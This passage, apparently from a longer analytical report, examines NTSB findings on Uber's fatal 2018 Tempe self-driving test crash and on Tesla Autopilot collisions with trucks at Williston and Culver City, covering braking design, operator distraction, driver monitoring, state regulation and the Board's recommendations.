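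Uber's limits would have mattered far less if the software had predicted Herzberg's path earlier. A car travelling at 43.2 mph can stop in about 40 metres without exceeding the deceleration cap or the jerk limit. Uber's car was that far from Herzberg a little over two seconds before the impact, when the software still classified her as a bicycle and predicted that it would continue along the next lane.

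### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was designed to warn the driver of a likely collision and brake automatically if the driver did not respond. The system was active whenever a person was driving, but Volvo had made it possible for Uber to have it switch off automatically when Uber's software took over.

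Fortune (2018) reported after the preliminary findings that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to reduce the potential for "erratic behavior". Uber and Volvo later gave the Board more specific reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake module to choose between the two systems' commands if both tried to brake.

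Ladkin did not fault Uber for this decision. If two safety systems run together, engineers have to analyse every way they might interact, which can be an enormous task. But he thought using different radar frequencies would have been better.

Uber's software could not brake to soften an impact, as Volvo's City Safety system could. The NTSB found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced, and concluded that switching off Volvo's system had made testing on public roads riskier.

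Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe. Its engineers used the car's known position and speed and varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle across 20 simulations. In each one she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated system detected her as a collision risk at 50 metres, gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

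The car did not always have to stop to avoid her. By slowing down, it gave her time to walk out of its path.

The simulated braking started 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. With steady braking at 7 m/s², the formula above gives an impact speed of about 8 mph when braking starts at 1.4 seconds and 17 mph when it starts at 1.2 seconds, so Volvo's result is physically plausible.

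The real system might not have performed as well. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation did not test whether City Safety would have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle at night, which Uber's software failed to do. The result also seems inconsistent with the system's specifications, and the NTSB does not explain the difference. According to the NTSB, City Safety worked for pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and slowing it to under 10 mph would require a reduction of more than 33 mph.

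Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre funded by insurers, drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the Tempe car, towards a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is better evidence than Volvo's simulation because the car's own sensors had to detect the dummy, and because Volvo did not run the test. However, the Board's summary of the test does not give impact speeds or mention the lighting.

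The Board also cited tests by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. In those tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of the technology avoided an adult pedestrian crossing its path when travelling at up to 37 mph. The Uber vehicle was going about 6 mph faster than that.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reached a similar view before the Board finished its work. According to Claims Journal (2018), its chief research officer, David Zuby, said that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. He said only that it was "possible" Herzberg would have lived.

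The NTSB wrote that the Volvo system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. The warning alone might have been enough to prevent the crash, but only if the operator had reacted quickly. By the calculation above, the car could still have stopped in time if full braking at 0.92 g had begun about 1.2 seconds before impact. That would have given her about 1.3 seconds after the warning to look up, understand the danger and press the pedal. A slightly later response could still have reduced the impact speed.

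### Braking changes before testing resumed

By the time Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed three of the four design choices. It removed action suppression in stages, first shortening it to less than a second and testing the effect. It allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, so the software could reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. Neither NTSB report mentions a change to the braking cap.

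If the cap stayed at 7 m/s² under the new rules, the same calculation from 1.2 seconds gives an impact at about 23 mph rather than 39 mph. The car would probably still have hit her unless the software also predicted her path sooner, as it did in Uber's own simulation.

Nine months after the crash, Uber was also keeping Volvo's warning and braking systems on while its own software was driving. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both try to brake. These changes solved the two technical problems that had justified switching Volvo's system off.

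These changes risked making the car brake hard for false alarms more often. Uber told investigators that it had seen no increase, but it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs much less distance to stop and has more time to confirm a hazard, so the result is weak evidence of how often the new software would have braked needlessly at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe.

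## Tempe: the operator, the company and the state

In its statement of probable cause, the Board attributed the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her own phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and lacking an adequate way to deal with automation complacency. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona Department of Transportation oversaw the testing too loosely. The statement does not mention the changing labels or the suppressed braking.

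The NTSB never directly explains why it put the operator first, but its analysis chapter suggests a reason. The NTSB treated the failure to recognise a pedestrian as a foreseeable fault in unfinished software, which another safeguard should have caught, and the operator was the only safeguard left.

### What the operator was doing

Rafaela Vasquez, then 44, had worked for Uber as a test operator since June 2017. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

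Video from a camera facing the driver's seat shows Vasquez taking a phone out of a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. The car then spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of that moving time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first lap of the route.

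In roughly the last three minutes before the impact, Vasquez looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last glance began six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg. Vasquez looked up again with about one second left.

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet used to log unusual events. But the tablet's logs show that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes before the crash and that it had displayed nothing that needed a response. Records that Tempe police obtained from streaming companies show that her account streamed a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

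The camera did not record the phone's screen, so the Board inferred what the operator was looking at from the direction of her gaze and the streaming records. The inference is strong, and even if she was only listening to the programme, the video shows that she was not watching the road.

### How long an attentive driver would have had

Four nights after the crash, a Tempe police officer in dark clothing stood on Mill Avenue holding a bicycle, while another drove the same Volvo towards the spot at 5 mph. The second officer could see the first from 637 feet away, but knew what to look for and had plenty of time, so the test proves only that the road was bright enough to see someone. Board investigators who visited at the same hour also found the road considerably brighter than it looks in the dash-camera video.

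The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. For the upper figure, the Board counted from the moment the sensors first detected her, when the car was still in a curve. Drivers in a curve rarely look beyond their own lanes, so the Board also counted from when the car reached the straight section of road, 3.9 seconds before impact. From that point, a driver had 1.9 seconds to begin braking as hard as possible.

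This estimate looks slightly cautious. The Board seems to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact, but a braking car takes longer than a cruising one to cover the same distance. By the stopping calculation in the previous section, the driver could have begun full braking as late as 1.2 seconds before impact, about 2.7 seconds after reaching the straight.

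However, supervising a car is harder than driving it in one respect. A driver who sees a pedestrian brakes, but Uber expected its operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, so an operator who saw Herzberg would first have had to decide whether the car was going to slow down by itself. The Board's estimate does not include time for that decision. Vasquez might still have avoided the crash if she had been watching, but with less time to spare than the estimate suggests.

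### The research on automation complacency

The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, drawing on several decades of research in other industries. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found complacency in people monitoring several simulated industrial systems, and Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) found it in air traffic control. The Board had also found it when investigating the 1995 grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket.

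In this research, people were less complacent when the task was simple, and they missed more failures when failures were rare. So people may supervise an automated system less well as it improves, even if it still sometimes fails. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and nothing in Vasquez's 73 trips seems to have taught her that looking away was dangerous.

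Complacency may not be the whole explanation. The programme started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so Vasquez's attention did not simply drift after a long uneventful drive. The Board described the 26.5-second look as deliberate. Dozens of safe trips could have made her willing to take the risk, which would still be complacency. But the Board had no video from her earlier shifts to show when the habit began.

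### Uber's supervision of its operators

When Vasquez started training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop from the passenger seat. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told investigators that a new tablet had made recording easy enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to put more cars on the road.

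The remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. She no longer had a colleague beside her who might have spotted a hazard or objected to the phone. The NTSB concluded that having only one operator increased the demands on her and removed a safeguard.

Uber's cabin cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, part of the docket, Uber's disciplinary scale called for dismissal for any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

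Uber told its operators about the phone rules but did not enforce them. Trainers covered the rules in Vasquez's first week, she signed a general agreement to follow company policy, and posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban. Uber also did not enforce its drug-testing policy, which required tests before hiring, at random and after a crash. Vasquez never took a test, even after the crash. A police expert who examined her at the scene saw no reason to suspect impairment.

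The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no background in safety management. The docket report says the group also had a technical team working on system safety, which the Board's final report omits. The Board's criticism still holds, because nobody had the separate job of assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

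The 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode gave little warning of this one. Other vehicles rear-ended the test cars 25 times and sideswiped them eight times. In two incidents, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. The test car hit something in only two cases. In one, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. In the other, the car struck a bent bollard that leaned from the bicycle lane into the car's lane. That case most resembles the Tempe crash, because the car failed to avoid an object partly in its path. The Board does not say what the software had detected.

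By December 2018 Uber had put a second person back in each car and set up a separate safety department. It had also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes only began to address the problems.

### Arizona's rules

Arizona had almost no rules that applied to Uber's testing. Bills on automated vehicles failed in the state legislature in 2012 and 2013, according to a history by Arizona DOT (2025), and Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order on the subject in 2015. The order allowed testing with or without a person in the car, as long as someone could direct the vehicle if necessary. Companies did not have to apply. The department's history lists the "regulatory environment" and the climate among the state's attractions.

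Ducey issued a second order on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. It required companies testing empty cars to declare in writing that they met a few basic conditions, although the state had no process for checking the declarations. Companies with a person in the car only had to follow existing law. Uber always had an operator on board, so it never submitted a declaration.

Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing and called the crash "an unquestionable failure", as Automotive Fleet's *Arizona Halts Uber's Autonomous Testing* (2018) reported. Arizona did not change its rules, so when the Board finished its report in November 2019, any other company could still test there as Uber had.

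California required a permit, operator training and prior testing in controlled conditions. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and state officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had influenced it. A company testing above 25 mph there needed either two people in the front seats or one with enhanced training. Under that guidance, Uber's use of one operator at up to 45 mph in Tempe would at least have led an official to ask about the operator's training. It is harder to say whether this would have prevented the crash. A written plan would not have made Uber's supervisors watch the videos, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work.

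### The dispute over the probable cause

Critics usually object that the Board's wording blames a junior employee before the people who designed the system and decided how to test it. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. The job did not quite require an instant response, since an operator watching the road would have had two seconds or more. It was harder to keep watching through repeated laps in which nothing went wrong.

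The Board's evidence strengthens the objection. The Board treated the software's errors as something Uber should have expected, but it also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation. If so, Uber should have expected the operator's lapse too, and its decision to rely on one person whom nobody checked is the natural candidate for the main cause. In a later letter on automated trucks, NTSB (2023) warned that any system with a human as its fallback or monitor "presents significant safety risks".

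An attentive operator probably would have prevented the crash, but so would software that predicted Herzberg's path a few seconds earlier, and perhaps Volvo's own automatic braking. The fact that Vasquez could have prevented it is therefore not a reason to single her out either.

Defenders of the report can point out that 11 of its 19 findings concern Uber's system or management, and only two concern what Vasquez did or could have done. None of the six recommendations is about disciplining operators. In *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S*, the National Association of City Transportation Officials praised the Board for concentrating on "systemic causes". Research on complacency explains why a bored operator looks away, but Vasquez also broke a rule that she knew about.

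Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, added a concurring statement to the report. He refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". He held Vasquez responsible for using her phone, but he also considered Uber complacent. In his account, the company stopped putting a second person in the car partly because testing was going so well, and then failed to monitor the cameras it had installed. Uber's stated reasons for the change were the tablet and the larger fleet, so the link to complacency is Landsberg's interpretation. He also assigned some responsibility to Herzberg, while accepting that some people would see this as blaming the victim. He criticised NHTSA for offering only voluntary guidance.

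The critics are right about the probable cause statement, but not about the report as a whole. Many people, though, read only the statement or a headline based on it. AZPM ran the headline *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*, while FreightWaves, covering the same findings, ran *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. The statement would have matched the Board's evidence better if it had begun with Uber's reliance on a single unsupervised operator, and it could still have mentioned the operator's phone use.

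### The criminal cases

Uber never faced criminal charges. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, passed the decision to neighbouring Yavapai County because of a possible conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. She had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

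Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. She was the only person convicted over the crash, and the Board had named her first, but that does not mean its wording influenced the prosecution. Prosecutors had the police investigation, including the streaming records, and had to consider whether a particular person had committed a crime, which the Board does not decide.

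### The six recommendations

NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations on 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days. The statuses of the four open recommendations below come from NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated in April 2026.

| Number | Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open—Unacceptable Response |
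| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these reports and judge whether the safeguards are adequate, including the monitoring of operators | Open—Unacceptable Response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open—Await Response |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Open—Await Response |
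| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of the measures proposed for Arizona | Closed—Acceptable Action |
| H-19-52 | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks | Closed |

The Board's Tempe recommendations did not include any changes to tracking, prediction or braking. Uber had already changed its software, and the Board did not ask other developers to check theirs for the same faults.

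NHTSA already invited companies to submit self-assessments, but only 16 had done so by the time of the Board's report, though 62 companies held testing permits in California alone. Ensar Becic, the investigator who led the Board's work on Uber's software, said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Board member Jennifer Homendy said at the November 2019 meeting that the federal government and Arizona had both failed to regulate the testing, FreightWaves reported.

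NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. Its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to make progress. He asked the Board to grade this response as acceptable, but the Board did not.

Owens had a point about evaluation, since the Board itself recognised that a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings would be hard to devise. But without one, a regulator can still require a report, or ask how many people will sit in the car and who will check that they are watching the road. The answers would have exposed the weaknesses in Uber's supervision.

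The Board has closed its recommendation to Uber, but the date is unclear. The NTSB gives the date as 26 April 2024, but Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving group, published an interview with Robert Sumwalt as the Board's chairman that describes the recommendation as recently closed, with the rare grade "Exceeds Recommended Action". Homendy was signing letters as chair by March 2023, so an earlier date is more likely.

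A spokesman for Arizona's governor said in November 2019 that the state would review the Board's recommendations, AZPM reported. In April 2026, more than six years after the letter to Ducey, the Board still listed both as awaiting a response.

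## Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach: Teslas that did not brake for trucks

In three crashes the NTSB investigated, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck without braking. The trucks at Williston and Delray Beach were crossing the road, and the one at Culver City was a fire truck parked in a freeway lane. The Board had much less evidence than it had for Tempe, where it could trace how Uber's software had tracked the pedestrian from first detection to impact. Tesla's data showed how fast each car was going and when it had last sensed the driver's hands, but it was much harder to find out why the software had not reacted to the truck.

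### Williston: a truck turning across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a 2015 Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. The road has two lanes in each direction and a wide median, but side roads and driveways join it directly. A truck coming the other way turned left across the Tesla's lanes. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph and went underneath it, which tore off the roof and killed the driver.

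The weather was clear, and the sun was high behind the Tesla. Police cited the truck driver for failing to give way. The Board calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, and NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

The Tesla driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruise control setting to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the impact. The speed limit was 65 mph, but Autopilot allowed settings up to 90 mph there because Tesla's software classed the divided highway as a "preferred" road.

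### What the camera and radar could recognise

The car had a single forward-facing black-and-white camera and a radar with a range of 525 feet in ideal conditions, according to Electronic Design. At 74 mph, a car covers 525 feet in just under five seconds. The automatic emergency braking (AEB) activated only if both the camera and the radar detected an obstacle. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the agency's own inquiry into the crash, explains why this was unlikely to happen with a crossing truck.

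The camera sent its images to a chip made by Mobileye, a supplier of vision systems. The chip identified vehicles using a large dataset of pictures of their rear ends. This suited the rear-end crashes that AEB was meant to prevent, but the side of a semitrailer was not a "true" target in the dataset.

The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. This kind of radar measures how fast an object is getting closer. A truck crossing at a right angle has almost no speed of its own along the car's path, so its echo can resemble that of a road sign or a bridge. NHTSA says that carmakers designed their software to avoid braking for false alarms, but it does not say whether Tesla's radar picked up the trailer and rejected it.

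The warning system and the cruise control used the same two sensors, so one missed detection was enough to keep the car from slowing down for traffic, sounding the collision warning or braking in an emergency.

Other carmakers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their cars up to the 2016 model year, and none had designed its AEB to brake for crossing traffic. In the agency's track tests, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle that crossed or turned across its path. These tests are the best evidence that the Williston crash reflected a design limit rather than a fault in one car.

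The NTSB agreed that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". However, its report also describes a feature that might have helped. With the cruise control on, as it was at Williston, AEB could respond to an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. A trailer seen from the side seems to be such an object. Neither agency explains why this feature failed.

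Soon after the crash, Tesla said that the white trailer had disappeared against the bright sky, according to Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer*. This is possible, and it would explain why the camera missed the trailer altogether. A driver who had been following the truck told the Board that sun glare was not a problem, but low contrast can prevent a camera from detecting an object even without glare. Investigators could not check Tesla's explanation because the images they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

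It is also worth asking whether detecting the truck would have been enough. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a reconstruction by the agency's crash team, assumes that the truck pulled away from a stop in the median at 3.54 feet per second squared and had travelled about 72 feet when the car hit it. The Board placed the impact about 45 feet behind the truck's front end, so the front had crossed the car's path after about 27 feet. The time needed to cover a distance *d* from a standing start is:

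√(2*d* ÷ 3.54)

By this estimate, the truck took 3.9 seconds to travel 27 feet and 6.4 seconds to travel 72 feet. It had been blocking the Tesla's path for about 2.5 seconds, during which the car travelled about 270 feet. Hard braking at 0.9 g would have stopped the car from 74 mph in about 200 feet. A system that recognised the truck within half a second of its entering the lane could have prevented the crash, but only just. The system would have had less time if the truck never fully stopped in the median.

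### The steering-wheel check

The car monitored the driver by measuring torque, the twisting force a hand applies when resting on the steering wheel. It could not tell whether the driver was watching the road. If the car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. A chime followed 15 seconds later, and a louder one 10 seconds after that. If the driver still had not responded five seconds later, the car began slowing to a stop in its lane.

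On the Williston car, the first message came after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph. The delay was longer behind another vehicle than on an empty road. At 45 mph or less, the message appeared only on sharper curves. The driver could reset the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time Autopilot was on. The longest it went without detecting them was nearly six minutes. It displayed its warning message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but never sounded the second chime. The driver seems to have touched the wheel mainly to stop the warnings.

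The Board concluded that steering-wheel torque was a poor measure of attention, because driving is a visual task and a person can hold the wheel without looking at the road. Stricter checks already existed. A United Nations regulation due to take effect in early 2018 required lane-keeping systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off after a minute. Cadillac's Super Cruise used a camera on the steering column to follow the driver's head.

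The data could not show what the driver was doing instead, though news reports suggested that he had been watching a film. NHTSA's crash team found a laptop in the car and a laptop mount by the passenger seat, but no DVD player, and could not establish whether he had been watching anything. The Board found that he was inattentive but could not determine why.

### Tesla's logs

The car lacked the standard event data recorder that most American cars carry and that investigators can read with commercial equipment. Instead, its central computer continuously logged data to a memory card. A Tesla representative retrieved the data before NHTSA's crash team heard of the case, and only Tesla had the software to interpret it. The company gave the Board values for 53 variables over the 42 hours before the crash, including speed, steering angle, braking and the distance to any vehicle ahead.

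Investigators could check some of the logged data against physical evidence. After passing under the trailer, the car coasted for about nine seconds before hitting a utility pole. NHTSA's team calculated from the logged speeds that it should have travelled about 241 metres in that time, which matched the distance they had measured at the scene. The log also disproved a witness's claim that the Tesla had overtaken her at high speed while she was driving at 85 mph. The Tesla had been travelling at a steady 74 mph for nearly two minutes.

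But investigators could not use evidence from the scene to check the most important part of the record, which showed no sign that the system had detected the truck. On this point the Board had to accept Tesla's reading of its own data. The Board's report includes no radar echoes or camera classifications from the final seconds, so it is impossible to tell whether the sensors missed the trailer or the software discarded what they had registered.

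Even so, NHTSA examined a learned component in more detail here than the Board did at Tempe. It described the examples behind the camera's classifications, so it could name a kind of object that the system was likely to miss. But the Williston investigators could not show how the camera had processed this particular trailer.

### How NHTSA could find no defect

NHTSA had opened a defect inquiry, PE16-007, covering 43,781 Teslas in June 2016. The agency closed it on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect in the AEB or Autopilot. Eight months later, the Board found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance on it by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

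The two conclusions are compatible because the agencies were mostly answering different questions. NHTSA had to decide whether the cars had a safety defect. It found that the braking worked as Tesla had designed it and was about as capable as other companies' systems. The Board could accept that everything had worked as intended and still conclude that the design had helped cause a death, because it did not need to find a defect.

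NHTSA wrote that closing the inquiry "does not constitute a finding" that no defect existed, and it reserved the right to act later.

The two agencies disagreed about whether Tesla had done enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA ordered the company to explain what misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had foreseen that a driver might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and NHTSA thought the company's safeguards appeared to address the unreasonable risk. The agency could have decided otherwise, because under American case law a danger from foreseeable misuse can count as a defect.

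Tesla's September 2016 update probably helped its case. On faster roads, the first warning now came after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle, and drivers who ignored repeated warnings lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The Board considered the update and was still not satisfied. It had the better argument, because the update prompted drivers to touch the wheel sooner but did not check whether they were looking ahead.

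NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. This is weak evidence of how safe Autopilot was, because the figure covers all the miles the cars travelled, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had travelled any distance before Autosteer was installed. Other software changes, or drivers getting used to their cars, could have contributed to the fall.

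### The 2017 recommendations

The Board issued seven new recommendations after Williston, calling for better crash data, limits on where partial automation could operate, and better monitoring of drivers. The table lists the six carmakers that the Board identified as selling Level 2 systems: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo.

| Number | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | US Department of Transportation | Define the data "needed to understand the automated vehicle control systems involved in a crash", including the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions |
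| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a method to verify that makers of Level 2 cars limit the systems to the conditions for which they designed them |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the data defined under H-17-37 as a benchmark for new vehicles, and make it readily available to at least the Board's investigators and NHTSA |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Set a standard reporting format, and require makers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the systems on |
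| H-17-41 | The six carmakers | Add safeguards that limit use of the systems "to those conditions for which they were designed" |
| H-17-42 | The six carmakers | Find ways to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and alert the driver when it is lacking |
| H-17-43 | Two carmakers' associations | Tell members about the importance of the safeguards in H-17-41 |

H-17-41 responded to a gap between Tesla's manual and its software. The manual said that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads", meaning roads that traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. The software let drivers use it wherever it could detect lane markings, even though it had enough map data to tell road types apart. Board member Christopher Hart pointed out in a concurring statement that the manual was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway. He added that few owners read the manual anyway.

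In March 2026, the NTSB closed its three recommendations on data as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two crashes involving Fords. There was still no federal requirement for cars to record how their partial automation had been working. The Board replaced them with a new request to NHTSA, H-26-3, which lists the minimum data to be recorded: whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and whether it had faults.

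That would have made investigators less dependent on Tesla, but it would not have explained the Williston crash. A recorder that met only this minimum would have shown that Autopilot was on, with no alert and no fault. To explain the missing alert, investigators would also have needed to know what the sensors had detected and how the software had classified it.

The same report offers some evidence that H-17-41 was practical. Ford allows its hands-free mode only on roads it has designated, and the car enforces the limit. A second mode, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, still works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

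### Culver City: the fire truck behind the other car

At about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Model S was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing, because its crew was dealing with an earlier collision on the other side of the freeway. The Tesla hit the back of the truck at 31 mph. The fire truck was empty, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

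The sequence below comes from NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Tesla's speed | What was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 | Rising from 9 to 18 mph | A vehicle 30 to 46 feet away |
| 7 to 4 | 21 mph | A different vehicle, with the gap closing from 148 to 108 feet |
| 4 to 3 | About 21 mph | That vehicle moved into the lane to the right |
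| 3 to 0.5 | Rising from 21 mph | No vehicle that the system detected |
| 0.49 | Still rising | A stationary object, which set off the collision warning |
| 0 | 31 mph | The fire truck |

The Tesla accelerated because the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph about five minutes earlier, although he remembered setting it to 65, the speed limit. The car matched the speed of a slower vehicle ahead until that vehicle moved out of the lane. The system then detected nothing in front of the car and sped up towards 80 mph.

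Engineers call this a cut-out, which is difficult for any car because the obstacle comes into view late. The Board noted that several models had done badly in Euro NCAP's preliminary cut-out tests. Unusual vehicle shapes can also delay or prevent classification, and a fire truck parked at an angle may have presented such a shape.

Still, the car was going slowly and had some room to stop. If it accelerated steadily from 21 to 31 mph over the last three seconds, it covered about 115 feet. The cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 g, according to the Board's Williston report. Braking that hard from 21 mph would have stopped the car in about 30 feet. When the warning sounded, only about 22 feet remained. Even immediate braking at 0.9 g would then have cut the impact speed only to about 17 mph, and the AEB did not brake.

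Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle after the car ahead moved out of the lane, especially above 50 mph. But the Culver City car never exceeded 31 mph in the last 15 seconds before the crash, and it was approaching the rear of a vehicle, which is the view Tesla had designed its AEB to handle. A year earlier, NHTSA had reported that Tesla's updates for cars of this generation included braking for stationary objects in the path. So it is not enough to attribute the Culver City crash to a known design limit, though that is a reasonable explanation for Williston. The Board says only that the system was "unable to immediately detect the hazard".

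The Board did not have the evidence to say more. Tesla downloaded the car's data over a wireless connection and gave it to the Board on request. The data included a good record of speed, distance to the vehicle ahead, warnings and steering torque, but nothing from the camera. Although the Board's brief fully explains why the car sped up, it offers little explanation for the late detection and does not say whether the camera, the radar or the rule that both must agree caused the delay.

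The steering-wheel check did not help either. The car detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes that Autopilot was on, and not at all in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. The car's software normally gave its first message after two or three minutes on a freeway, but in slow traffic, between 8 and 25 mph, the delay was ten minutes. The Tesla had slowed to within that range, so no message was due.

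The driver told investigators that he had been having coffee and a bagel and had kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. If so, the check failed to detect his hand, which would be a second weakness in measuring torque, and he may have held the wheel for longer than the 78 seconds recorded. That would not mean he was attentive, however, since he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck.

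The Board had listed Autopilot's design only as a contributing factor in the Williston crash. The Culver City brief included it in the probable cause, along with the driver's inattention and his use of the system against Tesla's instructions. By then, every carmaker that had received recommendation H-17-42 had replied except Tesla.

The two Ford crashes that the Board investigated in 2024 followed a similar pattern at much higher speeds. In each, the vehicle in front swerved around a stationary car, and a Ford in hands-free mode then hit the stationary car at more than 70 mph without braking. The Board thought the Fords' systems probably could not stop for a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. A new federal safety standard for AEB now covers such situations.

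### Delray Beach: Williston again

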